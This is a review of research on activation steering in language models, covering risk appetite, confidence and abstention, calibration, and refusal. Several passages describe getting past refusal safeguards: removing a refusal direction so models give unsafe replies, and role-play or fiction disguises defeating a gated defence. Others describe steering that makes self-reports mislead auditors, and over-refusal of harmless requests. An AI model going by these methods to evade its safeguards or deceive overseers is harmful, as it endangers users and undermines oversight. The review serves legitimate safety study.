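Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested whether one vector can change both what a model does and what it reports about itself. They built risk vectors in nine ways for four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured behaviour with two psychology games in which a player turns over cards or pumps up a balloon for a growing reward, at a growing risk of losing it. They measured self-report with a personality questionnaire and a questionnaire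 on willingness to take risks. They steered the same middle layers for the games and the questionnaires, and counted an effect only if it was far outside the range that random vectors produced.

| Vector built from | Changed behaviour | Changed self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-taking or personality | 0 of 40 tests | 31 of 40 tests |
| The model's own choices in a game | 16 of 16 tests | Weak and inconsistent |
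| Instructions to take or avoid risk in a game | 11 of 16 tests | 24 of 32 tests |

This helps explain why Zhu and colleagues' word vector had so little effect on choices. The vectors built from instructions seem to change both, but the instructions included phrases such as "flip as many cards as possible", which can increase the number of cards flipped without any notion of risk. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed such cues from the vectors, only 32% of the effect on behaviour remained.

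The vectors built from a model's own choices had by far the largest effect on the game they came from. Only 7% of that effect carried over to the other game, so these vectors may have more to do with turning over cards than with risk.

Kocielnik and colleagues also combined a vector that changed behaviour with one that changed self-report, reversing the sign of the second so that the two would shift in opposite directions. Depending on the model, 69% to 89% of these combinations made the model report more caution while taking more risk, or less caution while taking less. Asking a steered model how cautious it is therefore doesn't show whether the steering made it behave more cautiously, and whoever steers the model could mislead an auditor who relies on its answers.

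A model's words and actions can also diverge when it is steered on traits other than risk. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) built vectors for altruism and forgiveness in Qwen 2.5-7B. When given $100 to share, the model gave away $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with the altruism vector. The forgiveness vector was less reliable. In a trust game with a partner who had betrayed the model, steering made its replies more forgiving, as rated by a judge model, but made its choices less forgiving. The steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence while sending cautious sums of around $30.

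Fine-tuning, which changes the weights, can make a model's choices and self-descriptions agree. One training set has 288 questions, such as whether to post a meme certain to get 100 likes or one that will get either 1,000 or none. After Gemma 3 12B is trained on only the safe answers or only the risky ones, its descriptions of its own risk tolerance match those answers, although no training question asks about it.

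This fine-tuning acts largely like adding a steering vector. It works even when it trains only a small add-on to a single layer, and the add-on makes almost the same change at nearly every token of an unrelated passage about poetry. Training a single vector directly instead gives slightly higher accuracy on new questions of the same kind. That vector and the add-on's change have a cosine of only about 0.5, so more than one direction can produce the behaviour.

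It is unclear why this vector changes both choices and self-reports when Kocielnik and colleagues' vectors mostly changed one or the other. The training questions cover many everyday situations instead of one game, which may produce a more general direction. The self-report test also has only ten questions.

### Betting in a game that loses money

*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) gave six models $100 to play a slot machine that wins 30% of the time and pays three times the bet. Each dollar bet loses 10 cents on average (0.3 × 3 − 1 = −0.10), so the best choice is to stop at once.

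They added up to five elements to the prompt: an instruction to set a target, an instruction to maximise the reward, a hint about hidden patterns, the payout and the win rate. In four models that chose their own bet sizes, bankruptcy rose from 11.5% of games with none of these elements to 16.3% with one and 59.0% with all five. Information about the odds doesn't seem to be the cause, because among prompts with the same number of elements, those that stated both the payout and the win rate led to fewer bankruptcies. The prompt alone can change risk-taking greatly, so a steering strength that suits a short prompt may be wrong for a detailed one.

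The study's current version also includes steering experiments on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Lee and colleagues compared rounds in which the model bet an unusually large share of its money with rounds in which it bet an unusually small share, after correcting for the balance and the round number. They then added the difference in mean activations between the two sets of rounds at six middle layers. In Gemma, each increase in steering strength of 3% of the typical activation length raised the bet by about 4.6% of the balance. Ablating the direction cut the average bet from 6.6% of the balance to 2.8% in Gemma, and from 21.1% to 15.9% in Llama.

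Lee and colleagues built a second vector from the internal features that best predicted aggressive betting, but it had no clear effect. They found these features with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break activations into parts that can be interpreted separately. A vector built by predicting the same behaviour from the raw activations did change bets. The failure therefore seems to come from how they built the second vector, and doesn't show that directions that predict risk-taking can never control it.

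Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, found another readable direction that gave no reliable control. People often take more risk after a paper loss than after a settled one. In Gemma 3 4B, a single direction separated prompts about open gains and losses from prompts about settled ones. Steering along it left the median wager unchanged, and the average wager rose slightly whichever way they steered. Steering also had only a small effect on the model's answers about whether an outcome was settled, so it may have been too weak for a fair test.

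Of Lee and colleagues' results, those from moving vectors between games are the hardest to reconcile with a single risk control. They predicted the direction of the change for ten combinations of vector and game in Gemma, and seven predictions were correct, one fewer than the threshold they had set in advance. As they predicted, the slot-machine vector, which made the model bet more on the slots, made it choose risky options less often in an investment game. Within the investment game, the direction for choosing riskier options and the direction for betting a larger share of the balance had a cosine of −0.67. An operator who increases one kind of risk-taking may therefore reduce another.

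### Finer control than prompting

Giving a plain instruction such as "be more cautious" takes less effort than using a steering vector, so steering is worth using only if it has some other advantage. The best argument for it so far is that it changes risk appetite more gradually than an instruction does.

In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) offered Llama 3.3 70B a choice between 50 tokens for certain and a 50% chance of a larger prize. A risk-neutral chooser switches to the gamble when the prize passes 100 tokens. The unsteered model switched at about 125, so it was mildly risk-averse. Strengthening two sparse autoencoder features related to risk lowered the switching point to about 75 tokens, and a stronger setting lowered it to between 65 and 70.

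Prompts gave much coarser control. Telling the model that it was "barely risky" had no effect, while "slightly risky" lowered the switching point to between 20 and 25 tokens. Even an extreme appetite for risk can't explain that choice, because a gamble with a top prize of 25 tokens can never beat a certain 50. The model was probably imitating the label instead of comparing the options. More elaborate prompts avoided this but didn't produce gradual changes in risk appetite. With worked examples that included reasoning, the switching point stayed between 97 and 101 tokens, regardless of how many examples ended with the gamble being chosen.

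*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) describes a similar difference for emotions. It models the value of a sum *x* as *x* raised to a power ρ. If ρ is 1, the chooser is risk-neutral in this respect, and a lower ρ makes each extra dollar count for less. For example, with ρ = 0.5, an 80% chance of $4,000 is worth only as much as a certain $2,560. Both prompting a model to be fearful and steering it towards fear lowered ρ. The fearful prompt almost eliminated gambling at all tested odds, while steering had a more graded effect.

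### From toy gambles to consequential decisions

In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2025) tested a financial choice rather than abstract gambles, asking Gemma 2 9B to choose between a fund that tracks the US stock market and US government bonds. As they strengthened a sparse autoencoder feature for caution, the probability of choosing bonds rose smoothly. When they instead told the model to be 10%, 20% or 30% more risk-averse, the probability jumped suddenly. Smaller increments didn't remove the jumps, even in the more recent GPT-5.5.

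In another check, which anyone building a caution control could copy, the model had to choose between two equally risky projects, one worth $12 million and the other $7 million. Risk appetite should make no difference here, and the steered model kept choosing the better project at every strength tested. When prompted with increasingly strong instructions to be risk-averse, the model eventually chose the worse one. Steering therefore preserved the model's judgement where prompting damaged it, at least on this question and a second one about bond prices.

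Chen and colleagues also report that prompting changed many unrelated features, while steering was more isolated. The setup of this comparison favours steering, because steering directly edits one chosen feature. Later layers can still spread the change.

Nearly all the evidence on steering risk appetite comes from toy gambles, and nothing depended on the models' choices. Even when choosing between stocks and bonds, the model was told that this was a simulation and that nobody would invest based on its answer. The test closest to a consequential decision is another by Chen and colleagues, in which the model classified company news as good or bad. Weakening a feature for positive sentiment made the model more selective about which news it classified as good. On past market data, this raised the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, from 4.24 to 4.51 for a simulated portfolio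 based on the model's answers. But the steering changed the model's optimism rather than its willingness to gamble.

None of these experiments covers medical choices, where the odds are often uncertain and the outcomes can't be added up in dollars. Most also measure single decisions, so they don't show what happens when an agent with tools makes many decisions in a row. A vector that keeps 7% of its effect between a card game and a balloon game may not work on loans or treatments, so an operator would have to test it on those decisions directly.

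## Steering confidence and the decision to answer or abstain

Answering a factual question is also a gamble, but the answer is either right or wrong, so an observer can judge whether the model was wise to take it. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *k* points and an abstention scores zero. A model with probability *p* of being right should then answer when

*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

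If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm, as it might in a tool for questions about medicines, the model should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. An operator who steers a model towards abstention wants it to withhold the answers that are probably wrong and still give the others.

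### Confidence and threshold

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, describe the decision in two stages. The model first forms a confidence *C* in its best answer. It then compares *C* with a threshold *T*, and the further *C* falls below *T*, the more likely it is to abstain:

probability of abstaining = 1 / (1 + e^((*C* − *T*)/τ))

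Here τ controls how gradual the switch is. With *T* at 77% and τ at 20 points, roughly the values they estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4o, the model abstains 73% of the time when its confidence is 57%, 50% of the time at 77%, and 27% of the time at 97%.

Steering could change either stage, by lowering the model's confidence in its answers or by raising the confidence it needs before it answers. The formula depends only on the difference between the confidence *C* and the threshold *T*, so lowering every confidence by 10 points has the same effect as raising the threshold by 10 points. Either change makes the model abstain more, but it still gives up questions in the same order. Steering improves the choice of which questions to skip only if it lowers confidence more on the questions the model would get wrong than on those it would get right.

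### Measuring confidence before the model can abstain

In the first of the experiment's four phases, models answered 1,000 SimpleQA questions that Kumaran and colleagues had converted to multiple choice. For example, the options for who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 were Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno, Kazuo Tanaka and "Golden Gate". The models couldn't abstain, so the probability they gave their chosen option measures confidence without influence from an abstention option. Because such probabilities are often too high, the researchers used another 1,000 questions to rescale them to match the share of correct answers as closely as possible.

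The second phase repeated the questions with a fifth option for abstaining. The prompt included a false warning that some questions might have no correct answer and the advice that it is "better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o had answered 63.7% of the questions correctly in the first phase. In the second, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong and abstained on 56.6%, which raised its accuracy on answered questions to 69.1%.

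GPT-4o abstained more often on questions where its first-phase confidence had been low. Confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty, its wording and topic, or how closely Wikipedia articles matched it. Kumaran and colleagues estimated GPT-4o's implicit confidence threshold for answering at about 77%. This estimate depends on the statistical model, since the coefficients they report for confidence alone imply a threshold of about 56%. With the same prompt, the threshold was about 74% for a DeepSeek model and 38% for Google's Gemma 3 27B. The researchers excluded Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of questions, so the evidence for the two-stage account comes from models that abstain fairly readily.

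### Steering Gemma 3 27B

The third phase tested whether changing confidence changes abstention. It required access to activations, so Kumaran and colleagues used Gemma 3 27B instead of GPT-4o. They built the vector from questions in the second phase that the model had answered correctly, which kept the difference between right and wrong answers out of the contrast. They ranked these questions by a margin:

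margin = probability of the best real option − probability of abstaining

The researchers selected 25 high-confidence questions from the top 75 and 25 low-confidence questions from the bottom 75, balancing how often the model had chosen each option number. Otherwise the vector might have captured a preference for answering "2" rather than "3". The model's average confidence was 64% in the high-confidence group and 29% in the low-confidence group. The steering vector is the difference between the two groups' mean activations at the last token of the prompt. Even at the highest strength, the added vector was only 6% as long as a typical activation.

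This small push greatly changed how often the model abstained on 500 new questions. Without steering, the abstention rate was about 28%. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, it rose to 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence and fell to 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

Kumaran and colleagues then estimated which stage the steering had changed. About 67% of the effect came from changes in confidence, which they measured as the shift in probability from the abstention option to the real options. Another 26% came from a change in the decision rule, meaning that the model became more or less likely to abstain at the same confidence. They conclude that steering works mainly by changing confidence.

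The 67% is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because the measure of confidence includes the probability of abstaining. Gemma always chose the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the abstention option was more probable than the best real option. Anything that changes the decision must therefore change this measure too, including a vector that only makes the model more likely to output "5", the number of the abstention option. The probability of the best real option also rose under high-confidence steering, but the five probabilities add up to 1, so lowering the probability of abstaining raises the total for the other four. Steering the model on the first-phase questions, which have no abstention option, would better test whether the vector changes confidence in the answer.

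### What the extra answers cost

The results do show clearly what an operator gains and loses. Accuracy on answered questions fell from 59.2% at the cautious extreme to 53.7% at the bold extreme, while coverage rose from 33.5% to 93%. For every 1,000 questions, this gives

cautious: 335 answers, 0.592 × 335 ≈ 198 right and 137 wrong

bold: 930 answers, 0.537 × 930 ≈ 499 right and 431 wrong

Moving from the cautious setting to the bold one therefore adds about 301 right answers and 294 wrong ones. The extra answers are right about half the time, so the bold setting is better than the cautious one only if the penalty for a wrong answer is no larger than the reward for a right one.

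The unsteered model's results complicate this choice. In the second phase, Gemma got 41.6% of the questions right and 31.2% wrong. The last three columns below subtract a penalty for wrong answers from the number of right ones.

| Setting | Right | Wrong | Score if a wrong answer costs 0.5 | Costs 1 | Costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steered to be cautious | 198 | 137 | 130 | 61 | −76 |
| Unsteered | 416 | 312 | 260 | 104 | −208 |
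| Steered to be bold | 499 | 431 | 284 | 68 | −363 |
| Abstains on everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bold setting scores best when the penalty for a wrong answer is small. When the penalty equals the reward for a right answer, the unsteered model scores higher than either extreme. When the penalty is twice the reward, the cautious setting still loses points overall, and the operator would do better not to use the model. The cautious setting scores higher than all the others only when the penalty is between about 1.25 and 1.45 points.

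These scores are approximate because the unsteered figures cover all 1,000 questions and the steered ones only 500. Kumaran and colleagues report that the unsteered model was correct on 60.5% of the questions it answered, but the counts above imply 57.1%. The higher figure would strengthen the case for leaving the model unsteered.

The cautious setting does poorly because the model is barely selective about which questions it answers. Gemma got 55.1% right when it had to answer every question, so answering 335 questions chosen at random would give about 185 right answers, and a perfect selection would give 335. The steered model answered 335 and got 198 right. The two-stage formula predicts this result for a vector that moves confidence, or the threshold, by a similar amount on every question.

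### Stating the threshold in the prompt

The fourth phase compares steering with prompting. Kumaran and colleagues told the models to silently estimate how likely their answer was to be right, answer if the estimate was above a stated threshold, and otherwise choose "5" to ask for help. They varied the threshold from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they didn't follow it exactly. For GPT-4o, the threshold at which the model abstained half the time was approximately

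1.80 × confidence − 97.6

A model that followed the instruction exactly would switch from answering to abstaining when the stated threshold equaled its confidence. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o abstained half the time when the stated threshold was only 46%. Even at 100% confidence, the formula predicts that it would abstain half the time at a threshold of about 82%. At 80% confidence, Gemma abstained half the time at a threshold of about 54% and DeepSeek at about 76%, so DeepSeek came closest to following the instruction.

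The prompt's wording also mattered. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* similarly found that some models barely change their abstention rate when the stated threshold changes.

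An advantage of a stated threshold over a steering strength is that the operator can calculate it from the harm a mistake would do. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold should be 80%. A steering strength of 1.5 has no such meaning until someone measures its effect. The operator still has to test both settings, because models don't follow the stated threshold exactly. Prompting didn't greatly improve selectivity either. In GPT-4o, each 10-point increase in the threshold raised accuracy on answered questions by only about 1.1 points. Kumaran and colleagues tested both steering and prompting on Gemma but didn't compare the two methods at matched coverage.

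### Stated confidence and actual confidence

Confidence in these experiments is the probability the model gives its chosen option. Users usually see only what the model writes, and many companies don't reveal the probabilities, so Kumaran and colleagues also showed each model its own answer and asked it to choose one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". This verbal confidence correlated only modestly with the probability, at about 0.3 to 0.4, and was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones than the probability was. But it helped predict abstention in all four models, even after accounting for the probability.

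*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) examined this difference in eight models, four of which reasoned at length before answering. Each model answered a question, rated its confidence, and later decided whether to show the answer to a user or reply "I don't know". Kumaran scored how well each measure of confidence predicted that decision and whether the answer was right, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Verbal confidence scored 0.16 higher on average for the decision than for correctness. The calibrated probability predicted the two about equally well.

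This gap could arise even if verbal confidence were just an imprecise estimate of correctness. If the model abstained whenever that estimate fell below some threshold, the estimate would predict the decision perfectly but correctness only imperfectly. Kumaran tested this explanation in the four models that answered without reasoning, by removing the part of verbal confidence that the probability could explain. If the explanation were right, only noise would remain. The remainder still predicted the decision, with a median score of 0.64, but its median score for correctness was 0.49, about chance. The test assumes that the probability captures most of the model's information about whether its answer is right. That is plausible for these models, but less so for reasoning models, whose uncertainty is spread over a long chain of text.

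The decision to abstain and the correctness of the answer are also largely separate in the model's activations. In Gemma 4 31B, Kumaran recorded the activation just after the model's answer, before any prompt mentioned abstaining. A linear predictor using this activation scored 0.94 at forecasting the later decision, while a similar predictor of correctness scored only about 0.66. The two predictors' directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.01, so steering along the decision direction would barely move the activation along the correctness direction.

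To steer the two kinds of confidence separately, Kumaran built one vector from answers with high and low verbal confidence and another from answers with high and low probability. The vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.35 to 0.48 in the layers of interest, so Kumaran removed from each the part that lay along the other. Steering Gemma 4 with either remaining part changed how often it abstained on 200 new questions. With the verbal part, steering towards low confidence clearly increased abstention, while steering towards high confidence reduced it by a smaller amount. The unsteered model abstained on only about 15% of questions, which left little room for a reduction.

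An operator could therefore make a model more reluctant to answer without using the part of its confidence that best tracks whether its answers are correct. This may not be possible in every model, since the two vectors in Gemma 3 27B had a cosine similarity of about 0.80 and Kumaran judged them too similar to separate. The steering test also measured only how often the model abstained, not whether the extra abstentions replaced wrong answers.

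### Matching doubtful wording to doubtful answers

A model can also express uncertainty without abstaining. If asked for the 29th largest city in England, it could reply "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" instead of "Bournemouth". In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) call the doubt expressed in the wording "verbal uncertainty" and use a second model to score it. They compare it with "semantic uncertainty", which measures how much the meaning of the answer varies when the model answers the same question repeatedly. If ten attempts name ten different cities, semantic uncertainty is high even if each reply sounds confident.

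Ji and colleagues computed a vector by subtracting the mean activation for questions that drew confident replies from the mean for questions that drew doubtful ones. In all three models they first tested, adding this vector made the wording more doubtful and subtracting it made the wording more confident. A vector built from one set of trivia questions also worked on two other sets, which supports their claim that a single direction controls verbal uncertainty.

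They then set a different strength for each question:

strength = semantic uncertainty − verbal uncertainty, but never below zero or above a fixed cap

Both measures range from 0 to 1. An answer with a semantic uncertainty of 0.8 and a verbal uncertainty of 0.1 gets a steering strength of 0.7, or the cap if that is lower. An answer whose verbal uncertainty is higher than its semantic uncertainty is not steered. The method steers only when a separate detector, which uses the same two measures, flags the answer as a likely hallucination, meaning a false statement presented as fact.

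This cut confident wrong answers by about 30% on average across four models. The table gives averages over three question sets. Its last two columns, calculated from the others, show the share of dropped answers that were wrong and the share expected if the model had dropped answers at random.

| Model | Confident wrong answers | All wrong answers | Right answers | Dropped answers that were wrong | If dropped at random |
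|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4% → 22.3% | 32.4% → 25.7% | 48.5% → 46.4% | 76% | 40% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9% → 29.1% | 46.9% → 35.4% | 45.3% → 43.4% | 86% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1% → 34.6% | 48.1% → 43.1% | 35.7% → 34.9% | 86% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7% → 23.5% | 29.7% → 27.0% | 64.1% → 62.9% | 69% | 32% |

Most of the drop in wrong answers came from extra abstentions. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the abstention rate rose from 19.1% to 27.9%. Other wrong answers remained but were now expressed with doubt, so confident errors fell more than errors overall. The method was much more selective than the fixed steering used on Gemma 3. When steering made Gemma more cautious, about 45% of the answers it withheld were wrong, compared with 43% if it had withheld answers at random. The two experiments used different models and question formats, so the size of this difference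 in selectivity is only approximate.

Part of the benefit comes from choosing when to intervene rather than from the steering direction. As a control, Ji and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B along random vectors whenever the detector flagged an answer. On one set of questions, confident errors fell from 23.3% to 20.1% with random vectors and to 19.0% with the real one, so the direction added little. On a harder set, they fell from 40.2% to 35.2% with random vectors and to 26.2% with the real one, so the direction accounted for most of the improvement.

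The method also takes a lot of compute, because measuring semantic uncertainty requires generating several answers to every question. A version that needs less compute predicts both kinds of uncertainty from the activations before the model answers. It reduced confident errors in Llama 3.1 8B from 32.4% to about 27% on average, roughly half the improvement of the full method.

### One set of features, three ways to express doubt

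If abstaining, hedging and giving a low rating all used the same internal signal, one edit could adjust all three. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-4B with short logic stories. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, but not the white one. When asked whether the pencil is in the blue box, the model should express doubt, unless the story also rules out the red box, in which case it should be certain.

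The model was usually right when certainty was justified. When certainty wasn't justified, the model gave an overconfident reply in 14% of cases if it could hedge with words such as "might", 27% if it could say "I don't know", and 80% if it had to rate its certainty from 1 to 5. It nearly always chose 5, so the ratings did little to show when it should be unsure.

Mazzaccara and colleagues looked for the cause with transcoders, networks that imitate part of a layer using features people can examine separately. They ranked features by how much more active they were in uncertain stories and how strongly they pushed the next word towards "might" or "could". Suppressing the top 20 uncertainty features reduced correct hedging from 99% to 0%. Suppressing the top 20 certainty features or random features changed nothing. The researchers conclude that this model expresses certainty by default, and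 expresses doubt only when a small group of features overrides that default.

They then multiplied the activity of the 20 uncertainty features by up to three on the stories where the model had been overconfident:

| How the model expresses doubt | Overconfident replies that steering corrected |
|---|---|
| Hedging words | 32 of 34 |
| "I don't know" | 30 of 82 |
| Rating below 5 | 1 of 241 |

The features that affected hedging also affected abstention, but they hardly changed numeric confidence ratings. In these cases, the model had given the rating "5" an average probability of 95%, which was too high for the boost from steering to overcome. A steered model could therefore abstain more often while still rating itself completely certain.

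Mazzaccara and colleagues boosted the features only on questions they already knew the model had answered wrong. Their result shows that the features can cause abstention, but not how many correct answers would be lost if the features were boosted on every question. Operators rarely know in advance which answers are wrong, and if they did, they could withhold those answers without steering.

### Better calibrated or only more willing to answer

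A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it rates at 70% are correct. Steering can correct a model's average confidence without helping users tell which answers are more likely to be right. Suppose a model is right on 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones, there are equally many of each, and it always states 80% confidence. Steering that lowers every rating by 20 points brings its stated confidence to 60%, which matches its overall accuracy. But it still gives easy and hard questions the same rating, and the gap between rating and accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of question, is still 30 points.

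In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) built a vector for stated confidence. They told three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, in 11 different ways, how confident to be, and contrasted high ratings with low ones on the same question. Ratings changed smoothly with the strength of the vector. On maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B's average rating rose from 18% to 86% as the strength increased, compared with 45% without steering. The vector may have changed ratings because it was built from them, whereas Mazzaccara and colleagues' features, which did not change ratings, were selected for their effect on hedging words.

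But Miao and Ungar found that stated confidence and accuracy lay along almost perpendicular directions, with a cosine below 0.04 in the model for which they report it. Steering along the confidence direction therefore adds no information about which answers are right, and they say that no single steering strength can calibrate all questions.

Their solution uses both directions. A linear predictor first reads the activation at the end of the problem and estimates how likely the model is to solve it. The method then looks up the strength that produces this number on average. For example, if the estimate is 30%, Llama's average ratings suggest a strength of about −0.5, and if it is 70%, a strength of about +0.5. On maths problems, this greatly reduced both the calibration error, which compares confidence and accuracy in groups of similarly rated answers, and the average gap on individual questions:

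| Model | Calibration error | Average gap per question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 → 3.7 points | 20.2 → 10.5 points |
| Mistral 7B | 35.1 → 3.3 points | 40.0 → 9.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.0 → 10.7 points | 36.9 → 11.8 points |

The second column matters more, because a uniform shift could have produced some of the improvement in the first column. The smaller gap per question shows that the ratings now follow the difficulty of individual problems.

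The model solves the problem and rates its confidence in separate runs, and the method steers only the confidence run. When Miao and Ungar steered a model that was doing both in one run, the more the steering changed its stated confidence, the less accurate it became. The reported confidence is an average of 50 steered ratings per question, which would take a lot of computation in a product.

The evidence so far suggests that a fixed steering strength mostly changes how willing a model is to answer or how sure it sounds. Calibration improves when the strength depends on a separate estimate of whether each answer is right, and most of the improvement probably comes from that estimate. An operator with a good estimate could show it to the user, or withhold answers that score below a threshold, without steering. Steering is more useful when the doubt has to appear in the wording of the reply,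 as in Ji and colleagues' method, because a number beside a confidently worded answer is easy to ignore.

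## Steering refusal without refusing harmless requests

An operator who steers a model towards refusal needs it to refuse more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones. The first experiments on refusal steering did not solve this problem, because they were designed to test whether a single direction could control refusal.

### One direction that turns refusal on and off

Arditi and colleagues tested whether a direction controls refusal in 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They tried adding the direction, which should cause refusal, and removing it, which should prevent refusal. Without steering, the models answered nearly all of 100 harmless instructions and refused nearly all of 100 harmful ones. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless instructions too, including one about the benefits of yoga. When the direction was removed, they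 refused far fewer of the harmful instructions and often gave unsafe replies.

For an experiment on how refusal works, a model that declines to discuss yoga is a success. For a product it is a failure.

### Why a constant push refuses too much

Suppose a model refuses whenever an activation's projection on the refusal direction is above 5. An openly harmful request is at 7, a disguised harmful request at 3, a question about how to kill weeds at 4, and a request for a soup recipe at 1. Adding 2.5 to every projection moves the disguised request to 5.5 and the weed question to 6.5, so the model now refuses both. No steering strength can make the model refuse the disguised request but answer the weed question, because adding the same amount to every projection leaves their order unchanged.

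Joad and colleagues measured this trade-off at several steering strengths. The table shows their results for Gemma 2 9B, steered along a direction built from harmful requests.

| Steering strength | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 25% |
| 30 | 97% | 59% |
| 60 | 100% | 99% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% |

Raising the steering strength from 10 to 60 increases the refusal rate by 5 percentage points on harmful requests and 74 on harmless ones. The near-total refusal reported earlier for this model was measured at a strength of 100, so weak steering performs better than that result suggests. The harmless requests are also unusually difficult, since the unsteered model wrongly refused half of them.

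Oddly, the weakest steering towards refusal gives a lower refusal rate on these requests (25%) than no steering. Joad and colleagues may have scored the steered and unsteered replies differently, so comparing steering strengths with each other is safer than comparing any of them with the unsteered model.

In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) also tested a constant push as a baseline for their own method. It blocked 99% to 100% of disguised attacks on three models. But Llama 3.1 8B then answered only 4% of the XSTest questions that sound harmful but are safe, down from 92%.

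Removing the components associated with false refusals from the steering vector helps only partly. Sheng and colleagues tested one method, called Surgical, that does this and applies the resulting vector to every prompt. It blocked over 80% of attacks on Llama and Qwen models but only 42% on Gemma 2 9B, and Llama's answer rate on the safe questions still fell to 62%.

### Steering only when a prompt meets a condition

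Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, put a gate in front of the push. Their method, CAST, uses two vectors. The "behaviour vector" *v* is an ordinary steering vector for refusal. The "condition vector" *c* represents a type of prompt, such as harmful requests, and determines whether to steer at all:

*h′* = *h* + *a*·*v* if the prompt meets the condition

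*h′* = *h* otherwise

To check the condition, CAST measures the cosine similarity between the activation *h* and its projection on *c*, which is the absolute value of the cosine between *h* and *c*, apart from a small adjustment. It then compares the result with a threshold. In the model Hermes 2 Pro, CAST checks the condition at layer 7 and starts steering if the similarity is below 0.048. An automatic search chooses the layer, the threshold and the direction of the comparison that best separate harmful from harmless examples, so either a low or a high similarity can meet the condition.

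The harmful examples were 4,050 machine-written prompts covering 45 kinds of harm. Lee and colleagues paired each with a random everyday instruction. They then tested the gate on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new harmless ones:

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

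For comparison, Llama 3.1 8B, which has had more safety training, refused 76.2% of the harmful prompts and 2.0% of the harmless ones when it was not steered. CAST therefore gave three weakly protected models refusal rates similar to those of a well-protected one.

However, the harmless prompts made this test easy. A typical one asks for two countries that use the euro. Distinguishing that from a request to glorify suicide takes much less precision than distinguishing a question about killing weeds from one about poisoning a neighbour. The harmless test prompts also came from the same collection as the harmless examples used to build the gate.

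Operators can combine conditions into rules. Lee and colleagues built condition vectors for hate speech, legal opinions, sexual content, health advice and crime planning, and made a model refuse if a prompt matched any of several chosen categories. Reversing the comparison makes the model refuse everything outside a category, which could confine a health assistant to health questions. The reversed rule also made the model refuse topics absent from the training examples, such as gambling and malware. Confinement worked better for categories that differ clearly from the rest, so confining a model to hate speech was easier than confining it to legal opinions.

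### Where the gate fails

When Sheng and colleagues applied CAST to three models, it blocked between 67% and 81% of disguised attacks, and the models still answered most of the safe XSTest questions. But the steered models solved none of the problems in two maths tests. Sheng and colleagues attribute this to the gate classifying maths problems as harmful, which is plausible because a gate fitted to separate harmful prompts from everyday instructions could classify an unfamiliar type of prompt either way.

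An operator who tests only on harmful requests and harmless questions that resemble them would miss this failure, so the harmless test set has to include every kind of work the product does.

The push can also fail when the gate works. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports a 100% attack success rate against CAST for three kinds of disguised request, including role-play and fiction. The gate detected the harmful requests, but the push then broke the replies into repetitive text, which the judge wrongly counted as compliance. Neither a more powerful detector nor other steering strengths solved the problem.

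The same researchers got better results by reading the refusal direction from a layer's own output, before that output is added to the residual stream. Of the steering defences they compared, this one had the lowest attack success rate, and it left over-refusal at the unsteered model's 12%. They measured over-refusal on the kind of questions they had used to train the detector, so the rate on other questions could be higher. They conclude that the best place to detect refusal may not be the best place to control it.

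A strict gate causes a different problem by leaving too many prompts unsteered. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reports that, in tests on toxic text, CAST preserved Gemma 2 2B's abilities but reduced toxicity only slightly because the gate rarely opened. Raising the steering strength doesn't help with prompts that never trigger steering. The paper proposes adjusting the strength for each input instead of switching steering fully on or off.

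Lee and colleagues describe a condition that could respond to the model's own writing as well as to the prompt. But according to *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which used their published code, the code checks the condition only while the model processes the prompt. So a reply that becomes harmful partway through, after an innocent-looking request, would not trigger steering.

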